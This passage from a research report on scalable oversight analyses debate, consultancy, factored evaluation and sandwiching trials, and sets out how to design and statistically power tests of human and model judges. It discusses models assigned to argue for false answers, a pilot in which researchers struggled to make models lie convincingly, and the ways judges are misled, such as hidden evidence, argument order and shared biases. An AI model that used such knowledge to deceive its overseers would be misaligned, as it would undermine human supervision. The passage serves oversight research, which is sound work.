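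More checks therefore protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail. The table applies these formulas to two cases. In the first, a tenth of the steps behind a false claim are wrong, as with the ferry letters. In the second, which resembles Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule, one of 1,000 requirements is violated. Each case uses the fewest checks that keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below 5%.

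| Checks done correctly | Checks needed, one step in 10 wrong | True claims accepted, at least | Checks needed, one step in 1,000 wrong | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31 | 20% | 3,152 | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% | 3,025 | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% | 2,998 | 5% |

For the schedule, even a judge who errs once in a thousand checks cannot guarantee that more than 5% of true claims get through. For the letters, a judge who is right 95% of the time is not good enough, but a majority vote of five such judges would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent. The value of *c* has to hold for whatever the AI chooses to show, including material that misleads most people in the same way. Ought's judges disagreed so widely about single steps that 99% looks very optimistic for claims about what a text implies.

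Zhang and colleagues also compared several small checks with one large one. In their example, a person checks a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers), either by multiplying them out or by doing five quick randomized tests that take the same total effort. They wanted to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The five tests met both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and 91.1% of true ones. The full multiplication accepted 93.8% of true claims but up to 6.2% of false ones, because a tired person may make mistakes.

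The advantage depends on how demanding each task is for the person doing it. The full multiplication also met both targets when the researchers halved its assumed mental load. They chose these loads for illustration, and their only simulations used a second language model as the judge, so nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

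## How to design a fair test of a checking method

To measure how reliably people check claims, an experimenter must already know which claims are true. The judges must be unable to find this out alone, because otherwise the test measures what they know rather than what the method adds. The experimenter therefore has to put the judges in a realistic state of ignorance.

### Creating the gap in knowledge

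The simplest way to design a fair test is to hide the text from the judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions about long science-fiction stories from the QuALITY collection. It kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone got right with unlimited time. Each question therefore had a known answer that skimming would not reveal. Judges began 91% of the debates with credences between 45% and 55%, so they had almost nothing to go on besides the debate. Each person judged only one question per story, because they would have started a second debate already knowing something about the story.

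Hiding the text from judges creates a knowledge gap that is easy to control, but the gap disappears once they can read it. When Kenton and colleagues gave model judges the full article, even the weakest judge did better than with any debate or consultancy. Hidden-text tests can show whether people reach the truth from evidence selected by someone with a stake in the answer, but not whether they could follow reasoning more advanced than their own.

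Experimenters can instead choose judges who lack the expertise. For their 2026 trial, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). People who chose a statement before reading any argument were right about half the time. A layperson may already hold a false belief about science, unlike someone who has never heard of a story. The researchers therefore asked judges about their beliefs first and made sure roughly half of those in each condition started with a mistaken view, so they could tell whether a debate corrected people or misled them.

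A layperson with a search engine may soon learn enough to answer a test question without help. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, slides from 2023, Bowman wanted questions on which even careful judges with good resources would still need the debaters. He proposed GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Others in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields struggle even with Google and tens of minutes. Because more reading time does not close this gap in knowledge, it is a better model of the gap between people and a much stronger AI. But specialists still have to supply the answers, so the test cannot go beyond what specialists know.

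Weaker models can also take the judge's place. This made it practical for Kenton and colleagues to make about five million model calls across nine tasks, and it lets researchers repeat a test with successively stronger experts to see whether accuracy holds up. The gap in ability between judge and expert has to be the right size, though. On tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues thought their weakest judge was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while their strongest was the same model as the debaters. Only the two judges in between provided much evidence about supervising a stronger system. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

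Model judges may also get the answers right without help. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading a debate, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also instructed models to answer as if they held false beliefs about a topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13% of the time under this instruction, but a model playing a misinformed person may not revise its answers as a misinformed person would. Trends among model judges are useful for choosing which methods to try on people, but they are much weaker evidence of how people will do.

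### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a test design for tasks that a model could do better than non-experts can, but not as well as experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result afterwards. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Clinicians would then assess the advice.

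Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. In the full design, the non-experts keep working until they believe the model is reliable. If the experts disagree, the researchers revise the technique and start again. The aim is a technique that works the first time, because when a system outperforms every expert, nobody will be able to check its overseers' work.

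Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit, too short to read a story in full. Unaided people got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. The model alone scored 66% and 67% at best, and people using it scored 75% and 77%. Published estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%, so there was still room for a better method.

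Two features of the trial would be worth changing. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers don't get that feedback. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants on each task, who had scored 84% on one task and 89% on the other without help. People who score that high are not non-experts, but excluding them after seeing their scores lowered the unaided baseline. With them included, it would have averaged about 63% and 57%, respectively. Screening participants with a short test on other questions would have avoided this.

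### What each comparison measures

A method's accuracy means little without a baseline. A judge working alone, who sees only the question and the possible answers, provides one by showing how often people can guess correctly. If a method does no better, the experts' arguments have added nothing. Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage for debate over the judge alone on tasks without a hidden text.

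When models write their own answers, judges may be able to tell which are correct from the answers alone. Elasky and Nakasako tested this on coding and reasoning tasks by showing judges only the answers. These judges did at least as well as those who read debates or consultancies. Without the answers-only condition, a reader could easily have concluded that the arguments supplied information that was already in the answers.

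A judge with full access shows the highest accuracy a method could reach. This ceiling is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* put it at about 92.5%, based on how often debaters considered the official answer doubtful or wrong.

Consultancy measures how well people judge when nobody opposes the expert. To compare it fairly with debate, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* let a consultant write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges had the same amount to read. Kenton and colleagues still call consultancy a weak baseline, because researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time.

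In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that researchers should let the consultant choose its answer. If the truth is usually easier to defend, a model trained to be convincing will usually choose the truth, even if it is inclined to deceive. One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments replied that an even split between right and wrong answers makes it easier to see what supervision adds. If a model is right 90% of the time, anyone can reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all". Another commenter doubted that the truth is easier to defend when the consultant has no opponent, because a layperson might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as one that it is irrational.

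The even split suits a study of how debate works. Someone deciding whether to use debate also needs to compare it with open consultancy and with accepting the model's answer unchecked. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, accepting the answer unchecked would have been right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. *Confirmation bias* took the practical approach and compared open consultancy alone with open consultancy plus some form of help for the judge.

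### Better than consultancy, worse than trust

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and gets 150 right. In consultancy, judges accept 90% of the arguments for right answers but reject only 30% of those for wrong ones. In debate, they choose the right answer 70% of the time, whether or not the model's own answer was right.

| Condition | Right, of 200 | Accuracy |
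|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, guessing | 100 | 50% |
| Consultancy, wrong answer assigned half the time | 120 | 60% |
| Debate | 140 | 70% |
| Open consultancy | 150 | 75% |
| Model's answer accepted unchecked | 150 | 75% |

The overseer would have done better to accept every answer from the model than to use debate. A study that only compared debate with consultancy would still report a success, because debate scores ten percentage points higher. Debate judges correct 35 of the model's 50 mistakes but overturn 45 of its 150 right answers. In open consultancy, judges correct 15 mistakes and overturn 15 right answers, so accuracy is the same as without them.

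Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *a* the chance that a judge keeps a right answer and *b* the chance that a judge catches a wrong one. Checking raises accuracy only if

(1 − *m*)*b* > *m*(1 − *a*)

To improve on a model that is right 75% of the time, judges must catch a share of its wrong answers more than three times as large as the share of its right answers they overturn. The debate judges catch 70% of wrong answers and overturn 30% of right ones, a ratio of 2.3, which is too low. They would improve on a model that was right 60% of the time.

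The same debate could still be useful as a filter. If the overseer sets rejected answers aside instead of adopting the alternative, 15 of the remaining 120 answers are wrong, or 12.5%, compared with 25% for the unchecked model. Trust also depends on the model behaving on important questions as it did on the ones with known answers, and a malicious model might not. Every report should include the unchecked score because it shows how much accuracy checking loses when the model is honest.

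### The New York University code pilots

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how researchers at New York University tried to use judges who lacked a relevant skill, instead of hiding a text from them. The judges, who could not program, saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one invented by GPT-4. Language models argued for the outputs, and the judges could search the web. High accuracy with the help of debate would have been decent evidence that people can supervise systems that understand things they do not.

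Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies about four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, and judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

The models were such poor liars that the pilots could not test debate, so these results don't count against it, even though they look bad. One function counted the sentences that began with the word "I", and its input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned the answer 1 insisted that the input met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. In the second pilot, a consultant stated that 14 is less than 5. A judge could distrust either consultant without knowing how to program or hearing from an opposing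 expert.

The researchers had included consultancy partly to detect this problem. A test of supervision across a large gap is valid only if a lone dishonest expert can often exploit that gap, so accuracy under consultancy should be low. When it was 100% and 90%, they concluded that the setting was invalid and dropped the project in that form.

The researchers could not easily make the models lie better. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to defending the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the refusals but also led the honest models to make more mistakes. Giving the dishonest model a doctored line-by-line record of the code running helped only slightly. The researchers had not tried a model that had not been trained against deception.

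The judges also rarely searched the web, and when they did, they often searched badly, for instance by looking up a variable name that meant nothing outside that piece of code. Searching should have mattered a great deal, because a capable liar could invent consistent but false rules for the programming language, and a judge who never looked anything up could not tell.

The conclusion about the liars is convincing because the transcripts support it, but the figures alone would not be enough. Ten correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a long-run accuracy of 69% even if the verdicts were independent, which is doubtful here because five people answered the same four questions. The average confidences published for the second pilot also imply that only two of its ten consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, so although judges caught both, the sample of lies is very small.

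Discarding tests on which the baseline does well tends to leave tests that favour the new method. Organisers can reduce this bias by deciding beforehand how often dishonest consultants must succeed, say in 30% of sessions, and checking this in a separate pilot before running any debates.

### Controls for judges of single steps

A test of factored evaluation needs the same comparisons and some further controls, most of which address weaknesses that Ought listed in its film-review experiment. Every judge should read the same amount of text, for example 400 characters, however deep the tree is. Otherwise, an improvement from adding a level could be due to the extra text. Even with this limit, the judges of a four-step tree read 1,600 characters between them. Adding a condition in which one person reads all 1,600 would show whether dividing the text is better than giving it all to one judge.

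No judge should see two parts of the same tree. With five judges per step, a four-step tree needs 20 people, and its depth-1 version needs five more. The same 25 people can work on every tree if a rota assigns each person exactly one step per claim. Deeper trees are harder to staff, since a tree of 121 steps would need 605 people.

The people who write the claims should not build the trees. One group can write a true and a false claim about each text. Other readers can then confirm the answers without knowing which claim is which, and the organisers can drop any claim on which these readers disagree. Experts should start building trees only after this step, and they should build one for every remaining claim, including the awkward ones. Assigning the honest and malicious roles at random, and having experts take turns at both, prevents the better writers from all ending up on one side.

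Organisers also need to fix the percentile, the threshold and the rules for excluding data before they see the verdicts. If they have no basis for choosing, they can set aside some trees to test the options. With 200 trees, they might try every combination of settings on 50 and report only how the best one does on the other 150.

### How many claims are enough

Suppose the organisers hope to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a gain and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If every verdict were independent, each method would need about

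*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

verdicts, where 7.85 is the constant that follows from those two percentages. Halving the gain they hope to detect would roughly quadruple the number.

Verdicts are rarely independent, because some claims fool most people and some people are better judges than others. Let *m* now be the number of judgments per claim and *k* the number per judge. Let *r* be the correlation between different judges' success on the same claim, and *s* the correlation between one judge's successes on different claims. The organisers then have to multiply *n* by

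1 + (*m* − 1)*r* + (*k* − 1)*s*

With five judgments per claim, 20 per judge, *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05, this factor is 1 + 1.2 + 0.95 = 3.15. Each method then needs about 1,112 judgments, from 56 judges on 222 claims. Ignoring the grouping would give only 353 judgments on 71 claims. Having more people judge each claim cannot reduce the number of claims needed below 353 × 0.3, or about 106. Both correlations are guesses, which a pilot should replace with estimates.

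In factored evaluation, all the judgments on a tree produce one verdict, so the 353 counts claims, not judgments. Extra judges may improve each verdict, but testing both methods on the same claims is a better way to reduce the number of claims needed. If only the better method is right on 15% of claims, only the worse one is right on 5%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, about 155 claims are enough. Comparing depth 1 with depth 2 on those claims, with five judges per step, one step per depth-1 tree and four per depth-2 tree, would take 155 × 25 = 3,875 judgments, compared with the 2,722 that Ought collected.

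The 25 people on the rota could make all of these judgments, at 155 each, but the result might then depend on those particular people, so a larger pool would be safer. The analysis should also allow for chance in both the claims and the people, for instance by repeatedly drawing random samples of each from the data and measuring how much the difference between the methods changes.

Published trials vary in how they handle related sessions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* collected 413 sessions from 19 people, often with several questions about the same story. Its main tests treat the sessions as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this is not strictly true, and they added checks to support their analysis. The *p*-value for their main comparison of debate with consultancy was 0.04, so if grouping had increased the variance by 10%, the result would have missed the usual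 5% standard.

Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate and, in their analysis, grouped people who had deliberated in the same room. They calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants and recruited 507, about 100 for each of five conditions. By the formula above, a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so the trial could easily miss a smaller improvement that would still be useful to an overseer.

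## Human trials in which judges hear both sides

In most experiments with human judges, one person reads everything both experts write and then picks an answer. These trials test whether an opponent helps the judge, but not whether several people can check an argument by each judging separate steps. The results still matter for factored evaluation because it also gives every step an opponent.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with opposing views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Two fact-checking studies, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), gave people a short machine-written case for each side. The table compares these three studies with four others.

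| Trial | Judges | Task | Who argued | Compared with | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Paid judges | Questions about long stories they had not read in full | People, for one or two turns | No arguments | No gain |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) | 19 people, 413 sessions | Questions about hidden stories | People, with GPT-4 in some sessions | Consultancy | 84%, against 74% (human experts) |
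| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Trained, paid judges | Questions about hidden stories | Language models | Consultancy | 88%, higher than consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | 68 people, 896 sessions | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | Consultancy | 70%, against 60% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 507 people, one session each | Little-known science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 | Consultancy | 58%, against 49% |
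| Si and colleagues (2023) | 80 people | Claims about facts in Wikipedia | ChatGPT, for one turn | One-sided explanation; retrieved passages | About 69%, against 74% and 73% |
| Jain and colleagues (2025) | About 72 people per condition | Sentences written by Gemini | A fact-checking model, for one turn | No help; search results with quotations | No gain over no help; worse than quotations |

### From short debates to hidden stories

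The first results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about long stories. Judges who had not read the whole story did about as well without the arguments as with them. Letting each side respond to the other once made no difference.

A year later, the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. The debates were also about a third shorter. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and their judges were right 88% of the time, again more often than under consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

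The two later trials differed from the earlier debates in several ways. Their judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, so the arguments had more to add. In the 2023 trial, judges could also ask questions and continue until they felt ready to decide, whereas the earlier debates stopped after one or two turns. Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges did better with arguments than without them, while the later trials mainly tested whether judges did better with two advocates than with one. This change in comparison alone cannot explain the better results, because 84% and 88% are also far above guessing. But no trial varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

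The mistakes in the 2023 trial suggest that stronger experts might make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' mistakes came from errors by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters improve. In consultancies with people, 52% came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence, which better consultants should do more often. Accuracy did rise in debate and fall in consultancy when people replaced GPT-4 as the experts. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes. These results are encouraging for debate, but the comparison between people and GPT-4 covers only two levels of skill.

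### Judges who already have an opinion

An overseer will often already have an opinion about the claim to be checked, whereas few people have one about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman and colleagues therefore screened 650 people and chose 34 who shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These participants judged 121 claims that experts had compared with journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could ask it questions.

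| Judges' prior view | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both among people with consensus views and among sceptics. Consultancy made the consensus group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy in the consensus group, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics. The researchers treat these gaps as the improvement from debate, and so describe it as most helpful to people with consensus views. The gap among sceptics could easily be due to chance.

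Consultants did the most harm when they argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. In those cases, people with consensus views gave up the right answer 61% of the time, and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident-sounding machine, but the trial did not test that. Across all consultancies, judges ended up accepting 84% of the consultants' true positions and 63% of their false ones.

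Debate also led judges to report more sensible confidence. Their average Brier penalty was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

The 896 sessions came from only 68 people. If different judges' results on the same claim correlate at 0.3, and one judge's results on different claims correlate at 0.05, the sessions carry as much information as a little under half that number of independent verdicts. Even then, chance would be unlikely to produce the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the human result covers a single subject.

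### The trial with 507 people

The largest of these trials tested judges who knew little about the subject, half of whom started out mistaken. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

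In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their turns simultaneously, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The copy defending the false statement also had to argue from a broader falsehood. One debate was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had only paid for research and then lost interest. The honest debater pointed to Concorde. Its opponent, whose broader falsehood was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.

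Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 38 were right beforehand (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen corrected a mistake and four changed a right answer to a wrong one. This change remains statistically significant after correcting for the study's many other tests. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right beforehand (51.3%) and 39 afterwards (48.8%). Sixteen corrected a mistake and eighteen changed a right answer to a wrong one.

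Another 89 people answered a second question on the same general topic after the debate. Someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this group scored about the same as the people who answered the same question twice. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and with a group this small, the similar scores could be due to chance. The true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction.

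### Whether debate beat consultancy directly

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but they do not report a direct comparison of the two for human judges. Their conclusion does not show that debate is better than consultancy, because one change in accuracy can be statistically significant when another is not, even if the two differ only slightly.

The counts allow a significance test. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in four. The changes in accuracy give stronger evidence of a difference. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy, and a difference at least that large would arise only about one time in thirty.

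The two results differ because the debate group started ten points lower. If people's first answers were mostly guesses, that low start was bad luck, and the group's accuracy would probably have risen towards 50% whatever it read. Comparing the changes would then wrongly attribute that rise to debate.

More data from the same trial reduce this problem. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Adding them brings the number of debate judges to 324, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The debate judges' initial accuracy is then within three percentage points of the consultancy group's, and the two ways of comparing give nearly the same result.

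| Debate judges included | Final accuracy, debate and consultancy | *p*-value | Change in accuracy, debate and consultancy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 57.6% and 48.8% | 0.25 | +16.3 and −2.5 points | 0.03 |
| All 324 | 58.6% and 48.8% | 0.11 | +10.2 and −2.5 points | 0.10 |

The best estimate is therefore that debate beat consultancy by 10 to 13 points, about the same as in the earlier trials, but this trial alone cannot rule out that there was no difference. Reliably distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 people in each condition, and only 80 took part in a consultancy.

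The opponent in a debate seems mainly to stop people from being talked out of right answers. People abandoned 16% of their right answers after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, although nobody had predicted it in advance. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes, with people correcting 35% of theirs after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. The COVID-19 trial shows the same pattern. Among judges who began confident and right, 13% changed to the wrong answer after a debate and 27% after a consultancy, while consultancy corrected at least as many confident mistakes as debate did.

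The conditions differed in more than the presence of an opponent. Debate judges had up to 600 words of argument to read, while a consultant wrote up to 300. Consultancy judges could ask questions, which should have helped them. The conditions were also run as separate studies with different average pay, £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, and the better-paid judges may have read more carefully.

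Accuracy of about 59% is also low compared with the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story trials. One likely reason is that nothing in these debates kept the debaters from making false claims, whereas judges in the hidden-story trials could rely on quotations. For example, a judge reading about supersonic aircraft saw one model assert that Concorde had carried passengers and another deny that such aircraft worked, and had been told not to look anything up.

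### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy by combining judges. After the trial, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate (43.1%) and 45 afterwards (62.5%). Giving more weight to confident members raised these counts to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%).

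These gains of 19 points compare votes before a debate with votes after it, so most of the improvement comes from the debate. The effect of voting is the difference between the groups and single judges. After the debate, the judges used to form the groups were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the result for simple voting. Voting therefore added about four points, roughly what theory predicts. Weighting votes by confidence gave the correct answer in only two more groups, which is weak evidence that weighting helps.

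Discussion did not clearly improve the judges' accuracy. In one condition, 127 people met online in groups of two to four and talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Before the discussion 80 of them were right, and afterwards 79 were, because six had corrected a mistake and seven had given up a right answer. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 on the 100-point scale. In another condition, 105 people each held a discussion with two language models that took opposite sides. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be luck. Collecting separate votes is cheaper than arranging a conversation, and here it worked at least as well.

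Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more accurate, so dropping unsure verdicts raised accuracy. But raising the minimum confidence rating from 75 to 85 added only one percentage point and left just 28% of the verdicts, so an overseer who required that much confidence would have to settle most questions some other way. Rising confidence was also a poor sign of improving accuracy. Confidence rose most among the people who questioned a consultant, from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly.

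### Model judges given the same debates

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models, which made most of the study's roughly 75,000 model decisions. The results were more mixed than the contrast in the paper's title between people, who correct their judgments through debate, and weaker models, which do not. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, and by a similar amount after consultancy. The accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed.

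Even after reading a debate, laypeople were much less accurate than the systems they were judging. They were right 59% of the time, while all five models scored 85% or more before reading anything.

People and models responded differently when they started with a false general belief. Among people, debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief the researchers had told it to hold. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with a true one. Results for other models varied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% despite its false belief. The researchers acknowledge that models in such a test may just be following instructions.

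The order of the arguments badly misled small models. When given true beliefs, Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, was right 95% of the time if the true side's argument came first and 29% of the time if it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. This is another reason to present debates in both orders and to distrust verdicts that change with the order.

Increasing model panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve their performance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven that mixed models and personas did better, improving from 58% to 64% during discussion.

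Rahman and colleagues found that models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without such a persona. The models may have known more about the pandemic, so this is not good evidence that a persona makes a better judge.

Elasky and colleagues studied a narrower use of model judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They tested whether debate helps a weak judge assign better reward labels, the scores that tell a stronger model during training whether its answers were good. They compared debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer. Debate helped only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. It had no effect on code and logic problems where the critic had no such advantage.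 The same condition plausibly applies to human judges, since an opponent who cannot see a mistake cannot point it out to them.

### Checking facts with a case for each side

Outside the debate literature, researchers have tested simpler ways of helping people check what a model has written. A model that explains its own answer is in effect a consultant, and people trust it too much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* tested 162 participants on a set of answers, 30% of which were wrong. Its published averages imply that participants accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they read a model's explanation, 26% when they had the whole article and 19% when they had passages from it.

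Adding an explanation for the other side removes much of this misplaced trust. Si and colleagues gave crowdworkers claims that other people had written to be deceptive, along with explanations from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read only that explanation were right 35% of the time, while people who read a case for each side were right 56% of the time. But when the explanation was correct, adding the opposing case reduced accuracy from 87% to 73%.

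Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *m*, two cases beat one when

0.73*m* + 0.56(1 − *m*) > 0.87*m* + 0.35(1 − *m*)

which holds only if *m* is below 0.6. The explanations in the study were correct 78% of the time, so one-sided explanations gave the better average. An overseer who fears a few serious errors more than many small ones might still prefer two cases.

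ChatGPT also argued badly for positions it would otherwise reject, which gave the answer away in a way that a model better at deception would have avoided. In about a quarter of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they noted that both explanations had reached the same answer, although the researchers had asked for opposite ones.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder test. A model checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and the researchers gave human raters only the sentences on which the model had low confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60% of the time, and people without the model's help were right 69% of the time. The raters could search the web, and different groups also saw different parts of the model's work. One group saw a one-turn debate, made up of a full case that the sentence was accurate and a full case that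 it was inaccurate.

The debate did not raise accuracy. People did no worse than usual on sentences the model had misjudged, so the debate avoided the excessive trust that resulted from showing the model's reasoning and verdict together. But they also did no better on sentences the model had judged correctly, and the researchers suspect that raters ignored the arguments for both sides. Search results with selected quotations led to the highest accuracy, 73%, which was significantly better than with the debate. One-turn debates brought no overall benefit in *Confirmation bias* either.

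In a later round, once raters had more practice, even the quotations no longer helped, and showing the raters the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A trial with newcomers may therefore overestimate how much any form of help will benefit people who check claims every day.

Offering more than two answers did not solve the problem. In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on 416 people who checked material such as possible lies by AI systems and plans for unsafe actions. In one condition, a model offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason, without showing which was its top answer. When the top answer was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on a test of detecting models' lies and 16% of the time on a test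 about values. Choosing at random from three answers would succeed 33% of the time.

On all the items that the same model got wrong when working alone, majorities of three raters were right 37% of the time without help and 21% with the list. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of the help. The list also lacked an important feature of debate, since it gave reasons for each answer but none against the others.

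## Mistakes that judges share

If a judge of the ferry letter misreads "fifty minutes" as "fifteen", a second or third opinion will probably correct the mistake, because few other judges will misread the same words. But many judges who see only the sentence "Councillor Dunmore calls this progress" will wrongly take it as praise for the new bus. Asking more of them won't correct this mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong reading look better supported.

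*Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that shared biases can weaken a majority's advantage over a single judge, or even reverse it. For example, trust in the model they are checking can bias many judges in the same direction.

### Answering what you know and trusting the model for the rest

In the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better on exam questions than either people or the model alone. They seemed to have learned to catch the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

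Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best on the questions where they didn't ask the model anything. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. Alone, they would get the score that unaided participants actually got:

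0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%

If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 66% of those questions, its score on the whole test, they would get

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66 = 81%

This is more than the 75% that people using the model achieved, so the exam results don't show that anyone could tell when the model was wrong. The strategy also stops working as models improve, because the overseer's own answers add nothing once a model knows everything the overseer knows.

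The transcripts are not proof that people used this strategy, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The strategy also doesn't explain the results on the long stories, which participants had no time to read in full. On those stories, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, and people using the model still scored ten percentage points higher than the model alone.

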